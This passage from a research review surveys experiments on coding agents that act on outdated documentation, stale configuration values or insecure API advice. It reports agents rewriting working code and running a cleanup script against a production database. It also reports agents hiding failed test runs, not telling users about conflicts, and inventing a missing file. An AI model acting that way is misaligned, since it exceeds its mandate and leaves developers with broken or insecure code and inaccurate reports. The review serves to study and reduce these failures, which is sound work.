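In the two DeepSeek failures, the model rejected correct information that was newer than its training data. In one run it concluded that "v7 doesn't exist" and suspected a prompt injection. It raised similar suspicions in 11 runs altogether, though it accepted the correction in most of them. Opus never raised such suspicions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook and tells the model to treat it like a message from the user, while OpenCode presents it as a tool error. Correct, current information may therefore also need a trusted label for a model to accept it.

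YUL checks the version but not the code the agent writes for it, so it would not correct the agent's outdated information about a default.

### Supabase's instructions to models

Some vendors now write instructions for AI models. Supabase, a database company, also provides a login system. Older examples of how to connect that system to Next.js use a package and a way of handling cookies that Supabase has since deprecated. Its *AI Prompt* is a page of instructions for developers to copy into their repository and include when they ask an AI assistant for login code.

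Supabase's prompt forbids importing the old package, `auth-helpers-nextjs`, or using the cookie functions `get`, `set` and `remove`. It requires the newer `@supabase/ssr` package with `getAll` and `setAll`. It shows the forbidden code with nearly every line marked "BREAKS APPLICATION", followed by the correct code and a list of checks for the model to make before it answers. These checks resemble the self-checking that helped in Ashik and colleagues' experiment, but Supabase gives no figures on how well its prompt works.

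Most of the consequences Supabase lists would be noticeable, such as lost sessions and repeated redirects to the login page. It also mentions "security vulnerabilities" but does not explain them. The prompt is therefore mainly evidence that a vendor considers outdated login code from models a problem serious enough to address in a prompt. It does not show how often such code leaves a site unprotected.

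The required code also needs checking. Its example for `proxy.ts` redirects signed-out visitors to the login page unless the path begins with `/login` or `/auth`. A private page at `/authors` also begins with `/auth`, so it would be open to everyone unless it had its own check.

Once a developer has copied the prompt, Supabase cannot update that copy. Its instructions forbid the old login code and limit models to the code in the guide, with "NO EXCEPTIONS". If Supabase changes its login code again, the instructions in every old copy will also forbid the new version.

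## What coding agents do when documentation and code disagree

An agent working in a repository often has two sources of information about the same software, and they can disagree. For example, the instruction file may describe last year's login system while the code uses a different one. Four experiments published between August and November 2026 tested what agents do with conflicting or outdated information. In all four, agents opened files and edited code, whereas most tests of old API knowledge gave a model a single prompt. The four experiments cover the fourth step of the path, in which an agent acts on old information, and part of the fifth, because some recorded whether the agent told anyone.

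Only one of the four, by the security company Backslash, involved a safeguard. In that one, the outdated information was a configuration value the agent had read earlier in the session, not documentation.

### When a written standard contradicts the code

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) built a repository for *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* that contained STYLE.md, a list of ten coding rules, and existing code that broke either four or all ten of them. For example, one rule required the agent to handle money in whole cents, but the existing code divided amounts into floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. The agent had to write a series of handlers, functions that each deal with one kind of request. It received each task only after finishing the previous one, so it couldn't generate all the handlers with one script. A program then compared each handler with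 STYLE.md and with the existing code.

The agents followed the standard on every contested rule in all 39 trials. The trials covered three models in one harness, and a second harness built differently. The agents never edited the standard or the old code to remove the contradiction.

In some trials the standard described good practice, so the agents might have written sensible code without relying on it. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore ran other trials in which the standard required the worse practice and the existing code showed the better one. The agents still followed the standard. They divided money into floating-point numbers and recorded times without a time zone, although the existing code did neither.

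Another comparison measured how much harm a wrong standard does. The researchers ran ten trials of twelve tasks in each condition and counted how often the agent chose the better form.

| What the agent had | Decisions scored | Better form chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| No standard, only code showing the better form | 1,065 | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

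Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a team should delete an outdated standard rather than leave it in place. But even with no standard present, the agents copied the better form from the code only a third of the time. If agents treat safeguards the same way, deleting a false sentence about login checks won't guarantee that an agent copies the checks on neighbouring pages.

The design may have favoured the standard, because the tasks told the agent to reread it. In an ordinary repository, tasks may not mention the style guide at all. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether agents followed the standard because of its authority, because it was written as prose, or because of the order in which they read things.

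### When the instruction file is out of date

Xu and Wu tested the same kind of conflict with instruction files. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests and an instruction file that required different conventions from those in the code. Each project also included a request for a new feature, which forced the agent to choose between the file and the code four or five times. There were 16 kinds of choice, such as whether to report progress with `print` or with Python's logging system. For each kind, the file required one option in some projects and the other option in the rest, so a model's general tendency to use logging could not determine the result.

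Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each attempted every project twice, then twice more with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. There were 320 runs in total.

Without the added sentence, the agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices (649 of 720) and the code in 4.2%. The remaining choices matched neither.

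| Measure | Claude Code, no added sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no added sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

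Claude Code noticed the conflict in nearly every run but mostly followed CLAUDE.md anyway. In one reply, it listed four modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the current code as the mistake. A developer who reads such a reply can correct the file, but the agent has already written new code that follows the outdated convention. If the outdated line concerned a login check, the agent would already have created an unprotected page.

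Codex CLI usually followed the documentation file without mentioning the conflict. In 20 runs, it also rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The original tests failed in 17 of these runs. In one project, it replaced a fixed list of named values, `Column`, with plain text constants, so the project's tests could no longer import `Column`. Xu and Wu had restored the test files after each run. A team that lets its agent edit tests may not do this.

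The agents' behavior varied by subject. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration, while the agents in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment always followed the standard on money. None of the 16 kinds of choice involved a safeguard, so these results can't show whether agents would be more careful with safeguards.

The added sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. With the sentence in place, 91.4% of choices (658 of 720) followed the code. Users don't need to know which lines are outdated to use this instruction, which is helpful because teams seldom revise these files. But in all 40 projects the file was outdated, not the code, so the experiment didn't test the sentence where the existing code is insecure.

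### Why an instruction can outrank the code

Xu and Wu attribute the result to training that makes models rank instructions above tool output. The model receives the outdated line as an instruction and the current code as tool output, so it gives the outdated line priority.

Other sources support parts of this explanation. Anthropic confirms that Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message directly after the system prompt, which contains the harness's opening instructions to the model. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) states that models should give priority to system messages, then user messages, then conversation history, then tool output. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar scheme, in which each instruction's authority level determines which one applies in a conflict.

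Claude Code introduces the instruction file with emphatic text, including a statement that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". This text can't be the only reason agents followed the file, because Codex CLI adds nothing like it and followed the file even more often.

Xu and Wu predicted from their explanation that agents would follow the outdated file even after noticing the conflict, and that an instruction giving the code priority would reverse the result. Both predictions held. However, the reversal would also occur if models obeyed whichever instruction best fitted the situation, regardless of how they ranked tool output. A more direct test would swap the channels, putting a description of the current code in the user's message and the outdated rule in a file that the agent has to open.

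Mohammadi and colleagues' results make such a test more important. Their standard was a file in the workspace, so the agents may have received it as tool output, just like the code. If so, the agents followed it over the code even though it didn't have the higher rank that Xu and Wu's explanation relies on. However, the tasks' instruction to reread the standard may have given it some authority.

The ranking also doesn't fully apply here, because it decides between conflicting instructions. A line of code that calls the logging system is evidence that the instruction file is out of date, not an instruction. Xu and Wu recommend that model makers train models to make this distinction. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule to obey, whereas "We use print for progress messages" is a description the agent can check.

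Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of what the model decides. An agent therefore may not follow a correct security rule in the file, even though agents followed outdated rules in most of these tests. Anthropic also advises users to review the files periodically and remove outdated lines, but this works only if someone recognises that the lines are outdated.

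### Outdated commands and paths in real repositories

Xu and Wu invented the conflicts they tested, as did Mohammadi and colleagues. Mehtiyev and colleagues instead used three lines of documentation that had become outdated in active projects when maintainers moved the files named in them. They planted small bugs in the projects and gave agents the bug reports, with the outdated line left in place, corrected or removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code, attempted 22 tasks several times each, for 732 runs in total.

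For example, a line in the pyflow project's AGENTS.md gave the command `pytest tests/ifds`, but the tests are now in `tests/analysis/ifds`. The researchers reversed a condition in the code so that one test failed, and asked Sonnet to fix the bug. The table shows one run with each version of the line.

| Call | Outdated line | Corrected line | No line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the faulty code | Searches for the faulty code | Searches for the faulty code |
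| 2 | Reads the file | Reads the file | Reads the file |
| 3 | Fixes the condition | Fixes the condition | Fixes the condition |
| 4 | Runs the documented command, which finds no tests but counts as a success | Runs the right tests and confirms the fix | Tries to run the tests |
| 5 | Tries again to test the fix | | Confirms the fix |
| 6 | Confirms the fix | | |

Call 4 appeared to succeed because the agent had piped the output through `tail`, which hid pytest's error status from the shell. The agent had already fixed the bug at call 3, and the outdated line affected only its attempt to check the fix. Mehtiyev and colleagues picked this task because its runs varied least, and they chose runs with a typical number of calls, so the example is tidier than many others.

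Agents used the outdated test command in 78 of the 80 runs that contained it. In 64 of the 80, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of those calls as an error. In 16 of its 38 runs with the outdated command, Haiku also discarded the error messages, which made the problem harder to see.

The other two lines had less effect, as the number of runs that used the old path shows.

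| Subject of the line | Outdated line present | Line removed | Line corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Location of some code (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The difference depended mostly on whether the task led the agent to what the outdated line described. Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, so the agent needed the test command. No cog task needed the file that the outdated line named. In aghub, agents given vague bug reports went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku still used the old folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, even though Sonnet's report also included the function's current location.

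Correcting an outdated line worked better than deleting it. Without the line, agents in aghub sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code. In pyflow, Sonnet needed about 7.8 tool calls per run when the command was outdated or missing, and 5.8 when it was correct. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference is no longer statistically clear after correcting for multiple comparisons. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run whether the line was correct, outdated or missing, so a test of the finished code would have shown no difference.

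The agents seldom said where they had gotten a wrong path. They mentioned the instruction file before first using the path in only 2 of 133 runs. When the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet usually discovered that the test folder was missing while checking its own repair, so it mentioned the missing folder in 17 of 20 final reports. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet discovered this earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned the folder in none of 20 final reports.

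The agents did not repair the instruction files, and they never used a final report to recommend correcting the outdated line. In 22 of its 120 aghub runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of CLAUDE.md, often explaining that it had left them alone because they were not part of the bug.

Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that the harness could flag missing paths when it loads an instruction file, and that agents should treat a test run containing no tests as a failure. They did not test either measure. Both would help with a missing folder, but a false statement about a login check may not name a path for the harness to flag.

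### When a setting changes after the agent has read it

An agent can also hold outdated information that was correct a few minutes earlier in the same session. Rapoport (2026), in *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed*, tested this for Backslash Security using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. No person was there to approve actions, so only the harness's automatic permission check could block them.

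The test that involved a safeguard had four steps.

1. The agent read a configuration file, `config.py`, in which `REQUIRE_AUTH` was `False`. This meant that the service did not require authentication.
2. Rapoport changed the value to `True`, as a developer would before releasing the service, and did not tell the agent.
3. Rapoport asked the agent to write a settings file for production, the version of the service that real users reach, based on that configuration.
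4. The agent wrote the new file, and Rapoport checked which value it contained.

Both models wrote a production file with authentication turned off in 10 of 12 runs. Claude Code has a guard that stops an agent from overwriting a file that has changed since the agent read it. Here the guard never compared the two files because the agent read one and wrote the other.

Rapoport tested three other changes in the same way.

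| Change after the agent's first reading | Failure | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication turned on | Wrote production settings with it off | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| API key replaced after a leak | Wrote the old key into a script | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Database moved to a new address | Wrote the old address | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Branch switch pointed a cleanup script at the production database | Ran the script | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

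The last test used text files in place of real databases. Opus reread the configuration and stopped in seven of its twelve runs, and restored the deleted data from the project's history in the other five. A real production database would not normally be in that history.

Sonnet avoided the problem with the API key by not copying the key. In eight runs it wrote a script that reads the key on each execution, so the script automatically uses the new key if it changes. In the other four runs, Sonnet proposed this approach and asked first instead of writing the script. The same method could protect the authentication setting if the production file read its value from one maintained place.

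#### What the controls show

Each test had control runs that were identical except that nothing changed between the agent's reading and the later request. Agents never wrote a wrong value in the control runs, so it is unlikely that they failed in the other runs because they misunderstood the request or could not carry it out.

The controls are less informative about authentication than they appear. In the controls, nothing changed and `REQUIRE_AUTH` stayed at `False`, so a production file with authentication off counted as correct. The agents therefore produced the same value in the controls as in most of the failures. A useful extra control would set the value to `True` before the agent first read the file, to check that the agent writes `True`. The database address gives better evidence that agents can pick up a new value, because Opus wrote the new address in 11 of 12 runs.

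In one version of the cleanup test, Rapoport asked for the deletion directly, and a permission rule blocked both control runs before the script started. Rapoport acknowledges that this comparison proves nothing and relies instead on the version in the table, where the deletion was one item in a list of chores.

#### Small samples and a commercial interest

Rapoport warns that the results vary between batches and should be read as ranges. The two published results for Opus on authentication were 5 of 6 and 10 of 12, and those for Sonnet on the database address were 5 of 6 and 11 of 12. The batches agree fairly well, but they are small, so a result of 10 in 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 95%.

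Backslash sells software for monitoring and controlling AI agents on company computers, so it benefits when readers worry about this kind of failure. It also chose the four scenarios. But Rapoport reports results that weaken the alarming interpretation, such as Sonnet's handling of the key, and the recommended precautions don't require Backslash's product. They include having the agent reread a value in the same turn that it copies the value elsewhere, and starting a new session after switching branches.

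*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026), a university study, supports the basic finding. It gave three models 40 questions to answer from a folder of documents, and changed relevant facts after the models had read them. The models answered 37.5% to 60% correctly, compared with 100% when nothing changed. The questions covered general knowledge, so the study shows that agents reuse what they read earlier but doesn't measure whether this leads to insecure code.

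An alert that a file had changed raised the scores to between 57.5% and 77.5%. Liu and colleagues examined the runs of one model, GLM 5.2, and found that it was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reopened a file after an alert, and usually wrong when it didn't. Their system, Concord, replaces the outdated text in the model's context or forces the agent to reread the file. With Concord, all three models answered every question correctly. Concord does not correct plans or summaries that the agent has already based on the old text.

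### Why the results differ

Agents almost always obeyed the documentation in some experiments, while in others they recovered quickly or had failures that varied by model. Differences in the situations the agents faced explain much of this variation.

| Experiment | Outdated information | Did the agent have the current version before acting? | Did the old information cause an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
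| Mohammadi and colleagues | A written standard | Yes, in the existing code | No |
| Xu and Wu | An instruction file | Yes, in the existing code | Only when Codex CLI rewrote code |
| Mehtiyev and colleagues | A path or command | Usually not | Yes, though often hidden |
| Rapoport | A value read earlier | Only if it read the file again | No |

Agents recovered in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment because following the outdated line of documentation failed immediately. If the documentation names a folder that no longer exists, the agent has to look for the tests elsewhere. With an outdated convention, code written to either the old or the current version runs, so nothing forces the agent to change course, even if it has noticed the conflict.

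The percentages also measure different things. Xu and Wu designed every task so that the agent had to choose between the file and the code several times. Their 90.1% is the share of those choices in which the agent followed the file, not the share of ordinary tasks that an outdated file would affect. Mehtiyev and colleagues' results for cog show that an outdated line can be in the context of every run and make no difference.

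These failures need different remedies. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code had already read the code and still followed the file, so rereading the code would not have helped. The sentence that Xu and Wu added would probably not have helped in Rapoport's authentication test. It applies when an agent notices a disagreement, and an agent that never reopens `config.py` has only the old value in its context.

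An instruction file containing the outdated line "New pages need no login check of their own" would resemble Xu and Wu's conflicts most closely. The line is written as an instruction, it applies to every task that adds a page, and a page without the check still loads. These similarities suggest that an agent would often follow it, but nobody in these studies tested such a line. Models may be more cautious about security than about logging, although both of Rapoport's models wrote a production file with authentication turned off.

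It is hard to predict whether an agent will warn anyone. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code reported nearly every conflict to the user, while Codex CLI reported almost none. Mohammadi and colleagues found similar differences between agents when they deleted facts that a task required. In all eight of its trials, Claude Opus reported that it could not continue, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI carried on in all eight. Claude Haiku invented the missing file in three of eight trials.

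### The Amazon outages of March 2026

One recent outage at Amazon's online shop involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki", according to a public statement by Amazon about several outages. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and it described the underlying cause as unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user error have a wider effect than they should have.

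*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune report that draws partly on other news organisations, gives a less reassuring account. According to the Financial Times, Amazon's shop had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept customers from paying or seeing prices. An internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

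Roytburg quotes Amazon's statement but replaces "AI tool" with "agent", so it is unclear whether the engineer was using a coding agent or something closer to a chatbot. Fortune's headline links the website crash to the old wiki, but Amazon does not identify which of the incidents involved the wiki. The wiki may therefore have had nothing to do with the six-hour outage. Amazon also does not describe the outdated page or the advice, so readers cannot tell whether the error affected a safeguard.

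## How often AI-written code misuses security APIs

An agent that adds encryption or a login to a program must choose the right functions and settings, and a bad choice often produces no error. Several studies have counted how often models make bad choices. These studies cover the fourth step of the path, in which a model uses the information it has. Most of them tested models answering a single prompt. The counts don't separate misuse caused by outdated information from misuse with other causes, such as a task description that never mentions security.

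### The human baseline

*An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) examined how apps downloaded from Google's app store in 2012 used Java's cryptography functions. Of the 145,095 apps downloaded, the study's checker successfully analysed 11,748 that used these functions, and 10,327 of those (88%) broke at least one of six basic rules.

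The most common mistake was using an encryption mode called ECB. It encrypts identical small blocks of data to identical output, so an onlooker can see where the data repeats. Android defaulted to ECB when a programmer requested the AES cipher without naming a mode. The researchers found 5,656 apps that used ECB by default and 2,000 that specified it explicitly.

The encryption interface had stayed the same since 2002, so changes to the software can't explain this mistake. The interface's default was unsafe from the start, and its documentation gave programmers little help. Of the cryptography interfaces that Egele and colleagues investigated, only the random number generator had documentation that discussed security usefully.

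Programmers who tried to improve their code often fixed one mistake and made another. The developer of an open-source password manager first used ECB mode, then switched to one that needs an unpredictable starting value for each message, but hard-coded that value. A later version chose the value at random, but with Java's ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one.

Misusing a security API doesn't always give an attacker a way in. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) reports that studies had found misuse in 87% to 96% of Android apps that use cryptography, but hadn't examined how valid or severe the findings were. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* describes researchers who reverse-engineered 28 apps by hand and found that 14 were vulnerable to attack.

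### Advice that ages while the software stays the same

Security advice can become outdated without any change to the software, because attackers get faster computers or discover new methods. Version-matched documentation doesn't solve this problem, since the software still works as the manual describes.

#### Too few rounds for a password

Programs often have to turn a password into an encryption key, or store it in a form that a thief can't easily read. A common function for this is PBKDF2. It mixes the password with a salt, which is random data that should differ for each user, and repeats a calculation many times. In simplified form, with `c` rounds:

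```
U1  = F(password, salt)
U2  = F(password, U1)
...
Uc  = F(password, Uc-1)
key = U1 xor U2 xor ... xor Uc
```

The rounds barely delay someone who knows the password, but a thief has to repeat them for every guess. If the thief's computer performs a billion rounds per second, trying a list of 100 million likely passwords against one user takes 100 seconds at 1,000 rounds per guess and almost 17 hours at 600,000.

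The recommended number of rounds has therefore risen as computers have become faster. *PKCS #5* (Kaliski, 2000) recommended at least 1,000. *Recommendation for Password-Based Key Derivation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2010), published by the US standards institute NIST, kept that minimum but added that 10,000,000 might suit especially critical keys. OWASP recommended 310,000 from 2021, according to a customer's complaint on 1Password's forum, *1P PBKDF2 iterations are less than recommended by OWASP. Please do better*. By March 2023 its recommendation was 600,000, as quoted in Strathweb's *Beware of the default ASP.NET Core Identity settings* (2023).

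| Year | Publisher | Recommended rounds for PBKDF2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | RSA Laboratories (Kaliski) | At least 1,000 |
| 2010 | NIST | At least 1,000, and up to 10,000,000 for especially critical keys |
| 2021 | OWASP | 310,000 |
| 2023 | OWASP | 600,000 with the hash function SHA-256 |

The right number of iterations also depends on the hash function PBKDF2 uses. For the older SHA-1, OWASP's figure was 720,000 in December 2022, according to *Modify default rounds for password_pbkdf2_default_rounds to match OSWAP* (rouilj, 2022), a bug report for the issue tracker Roundup. Three months later, Strathweb listed OWASP's figure as 1,300,000.

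Even official sources disagree on the minimum number of iterations for password-based key derivation. *Password-based key derivation*, a security vendor's help page for AQtive Guard, lists a NIST minimum of 10,000 and OWASP's 600,000. Version 4 of OWASP's standard for checking applications recommended "typically at least 100,000". An agent could retrieve any of these numbers from a respectable source.

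In Java, the round count is a single argument:

```java
// Runs normally, with the minimum recommended in 2000
new PBEKeySpec(password, salt, 1000, 256);
```

Updating that number doesn't protect passwords that the program has already stored. rouilj pointed out that existing Roundup passwords would keep their 10,000 rounds after the default rose. The password manager LastPass had the same problem on a larger scale. The essay *Password hashing* reports that its defaults had included 500 rounds and even 1 before it adopted 100,100 in 2018. After a breach in 2022, users with older accounts found that their accounts were still set to far fewer rounds. Feisty Duck's *Password managers and PBKDF2 in the spotlight* explains that LastPass had set the number when a customer created a vault and had not updated it.

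#### Hash functions that people have since broken

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Many uses are safe only if nobody can construct two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Experts once trusted MD5 and SHA-1 for this, but an ordinary PC can now produce matching MD5 fingerprints in seconds, and researchers have broken SHA-1 too. Java still offers both, so old tutorial code that uses them still runs.

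A hash function's name doesn't always show whether the code using it is safe. OWASP gives an iteration count for PBKDF2 with SHA-1 because slowing down password guesses doesn't depend on preventing two inputs from having the same hash. An agent that replaced SHA-1 everywhere could change acceptable password code and lock existing users out. But digital signatures could be open to forgery if the agent left SHA-1 in place there too.

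### GPT-4's Java code in 2023

In *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write programs that use security APIs. They wrote 48 tasks for five APIs, covering encryption, secure connections, Google sign-in, fingerprint checks and checks for tampered Android apps. They gave GPT-4 each task 30 times and did not ask for secure code.

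Of the programs that compiled and used the right API, 68.3% contained at least one misuse. The rate was about 62% for Java's cryptography library and 85% for its secure-connection library. Every program that used the Google sign-in or fingerprint API contained a misuse.

Some mistakes are consistent with outdated advice. GPT-4 sometimes used MD5 or SHA-1, or encryption keys of 512 or 1,024 bits where experts now recommend at least 2,048. Some answers used MD5 in the code but recommended the safer SHA-256 in the explanation, so the model could state the current advice but did not follow it. Other common mistakes, such as writing an encryption key directly into the program, were never good practice.

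GPT-4 also used deprecated APIs. About 70% of its valid fingerprint programs used an interface that Google had deprecated in 2018, three years before GPT-4's training data ended. Most of its programs for detecting tampered apps used an interface that Google deprecated in 2023, after the training data ended. Newer training data would have helped with the tampering check, but the existing data probably covered both fingerprint interfaces, and GPT-4 still used the old one. The researchers left all of these programs out of the misuse count, so the 68.3% does not include this effect of outdated knowledge.

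GPT-4 misused Java's cryptography library about as often as human programmers do. Mousavi and colleagues cite an analysis of more than two thousand open-source Java projects, in which 64% of calls to the library were misuses. They suggest that GPT-4 reproduced programmers' habits from its training data, although similar rates alone can't establish this.

### Newer models given only the task

*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this work with GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an older model with downloadable weights. It used the 12 kinds of task that involve Java's built-in cryptography and secure-connection libraries, with three wordings of each. Each model wrote 30 programs per wording under each of 11 conditions, for a total of 23,760.

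In the study's simplest condition, the model received only the task and some instructions about formatting and compiling. GPT-5.5 wrote 1,080 programs in this condition. Of these, 1,019 were valid, and 373 of the valid programs misused a security API.

- Validity is the share of all programs that compiled and used the required API. For GPT-5.5 it was 1,019 out of 1,080, or 94.4%.
- Misuse among valid programs was 373 out of 1,019, or 36.6%.
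- Joint yield is the share of all programs that were valid and had no detected misuse. It was 646 out of 1,080, or 59.8%.

Joint yield, the share of programs that are both valid and free of misuse, matters because a model can lower its misuse rate by writing more programs that don't compile. Llama's validity was 90.1%, its misuse rate 58.5% and its joint yield 37.4%.

GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-4, whose misuse rate on these two libraries works out to roughly two-thirds. GPT-5.5's results may understate what newer models can do, because Lu and colleagues ran it with reasoning turned off and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

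Neither model misused public-key encryption or digital signatures. But in six kinds of task, including deriving keys from passwords and checking a server's certificate, every valid Llama program contained a misuse. GPT-5.5 had the most trouble with deriving keys from passwords, storing keys and opening secure connections. These tasks require decisions that the task description doesn't mention, such as where to keep a secret or how many rounds to use.

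The misuse rates may be too low because both studies appear to apply a minimum from the year 2000. Mousavi and colleagues counted a password function as misused if it had fewer than 1,000 rounds, and Lu and colleagues reused their criteria. A program with 1,000 rounds would pass, although OWASP now recommends 600,000 with SHA-256.

### What happened when the prompt included documents

Lu and colleagues then added security information to the prompt. They assembled 2,954 passages from API references, official developer guides, OWASP guidance, code examples and descriptions of known misuses. Four search methods each selected five passages per task. BM25 matched words, and the other three compared meanings using embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. In a separate condition, a researcher chose the passages by hand. In another, the model received no passages, only an instruction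 to write secure, modern code.

The table shows how far each addition lowered the misuse rate among valid programs, in percentage points.

| Added to the task | Llama-3.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write secure code | 5.2 | 18.9 |
| Passages chosen by word matching (BM25) | 7.9 | 23.4 |
| Passages chosen with Jina embeddings | 32.7 | 31.0 |
| Passages chosen with Qwen embeddings | 30.7 | 22.4 |
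| Passages chosen with OpenAI embeddings | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| Passages chosen by hand | 37.0 | 27.5 |

With the Jina embeddings, GPT-5.5's misuse rate fell from 36.6% to 5.6%. BM25 found a passage the researchers considered relevant for only half the task descriptions, compared with 86% to 92% for the embedding methods. That probably explains why BM25 helped Llama so little.

The plain instruction to "Avoid insecure or outdated algorithms and modes" removed about half of GPT-5.5's misuse, even though it didn't specify which ones to avoid. In many cases, then, GPT-5.5 could already write safer code and needed only a reminder about security. For Llama, the effect was small and uncertain.

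### Code examples and lists of mistakes

In four of the conditions, the researchers used the Qwen embeddings to select all the passages from a single type of document. The table gives validity, misuse among valid programs and joint yield, in that order.

| Documents supplied | Llama-3.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1 / 58.5 / 37.4 | 94.4 / 36.6 / 59.8 |
| All types | 97.3 / 27.8 / 70.3 | 100.0 / 14.2 / 85.8 |
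| API reference | 85.3 / 45.7 / 46.3 | 98.2 / 23.1 / 75.6 |
| Official developer guides | 79.9 / 39.4 / 48.4 | 99.5 / 14.0 / 85.6 |
| Code examples | 97.5 / 21.4 / 76.7 | 100.0 / 10.5 / 89.5 |
| Known misuses | 85.1 / 29.5 / 60.0 | 94.1 / 0.0 / 94.1 |

API reference text helped least. It describes what each function accepts and returns, but a function can accept an unsafe value. Code examples worked well for both models, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models rely more on the examples in documentation than on the descriptions.

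One measure isn't enough to judge the effect of the official guides. They lowered Llama's misuse rate by 19 points, but its joint yield rose by only 11 points because they also caused more of its programs to fail to compile or to use the wrong API.

When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a list of known misuses, they detected no misuse in its 1,016 valid programs. But the list's 13 entries were derived from the same work as the 13 kinds of misuse that the researchers looked for when grading. The result therefore shows that GPT-5.5 can follow explicit warnings, but not that it would avoid mistakes missing from the list.

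The ranking of document types is tentative. Only GPT-5.5's result with the known misuses differed from its result with all document types by more than chance could easily explain. The collections also varied greatly in size, from 13 misuse descriptions to 1,645 passages from official guides. The researchers had screened the 20 code examples to remove insecure ones, whereas examples from an ordinary web search would have been unscreened.

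### What outdated documents might do

If good documents reduce misuse, outdated ones could plausibly increase it, but Lu and colleagues did not test this. Their collection did contain one version mismatch, since its API reference covered Java 21 and the programs had to compile on Java 8. They found no compilation failures caused by the difference, but that result doesn't show whether older security advice increases misuse.

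An outdated document could also improve some parts of the code and weaken others. Kaliski's text from 2000 recommends a random salt for each password, which is still good advice, but its recommended minimum of 1,000 rounds is now too low. After reading it, a model that would otherwise have used a fixed salt and 100,000 rounds might switch to a random salt but lower the count to 1,000. A grader using the old minimum would record the better salt but miss the harm from the lower count.

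A fair test would have a model write programs with an old edition of a guide, with the current edition, and with no guide, then grade every program by current standards. It would also need to check whether the model notices a document's age. The previous edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Grassi, Fenton and colleagues, is still online, with a notice at the top that a new edition replaced it on August 1, 2025. Lu and colleagues divided web pages into passages of around 500 words, as many retrieval systems do. If a system divided the old guidelines this way, a model could receive advice from later in the document without the notice.

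### Cryptography in Rust

*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder, all of which were old by then. The models wrote 240 programs, each using one of two encryption methods, and every prompt named the library version to use. Only 56 programs (23.3%) compiled.

The researchers found a weakness in 32 of the 56, or 57%. All 32 handled errors in a way that could crash the program, for example if an attacker sent damaged data. Only two also had critical flaws that could let an attacker break the encryption. One contained a fixed key, and the other used the same nonce twice. A nonce is a value that a program must use only once with a given key, because repeating it can expose the messages.

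None of the 56 programs used a deprecated interface, but this isn't evidence that the models' knowledge was current. The researchers' checker looked for interfaces such as `NewAead`, which the library's makers had removed. Rust's compiler would normally report an error and reject a program that called one, so such a program would not be among the 56.

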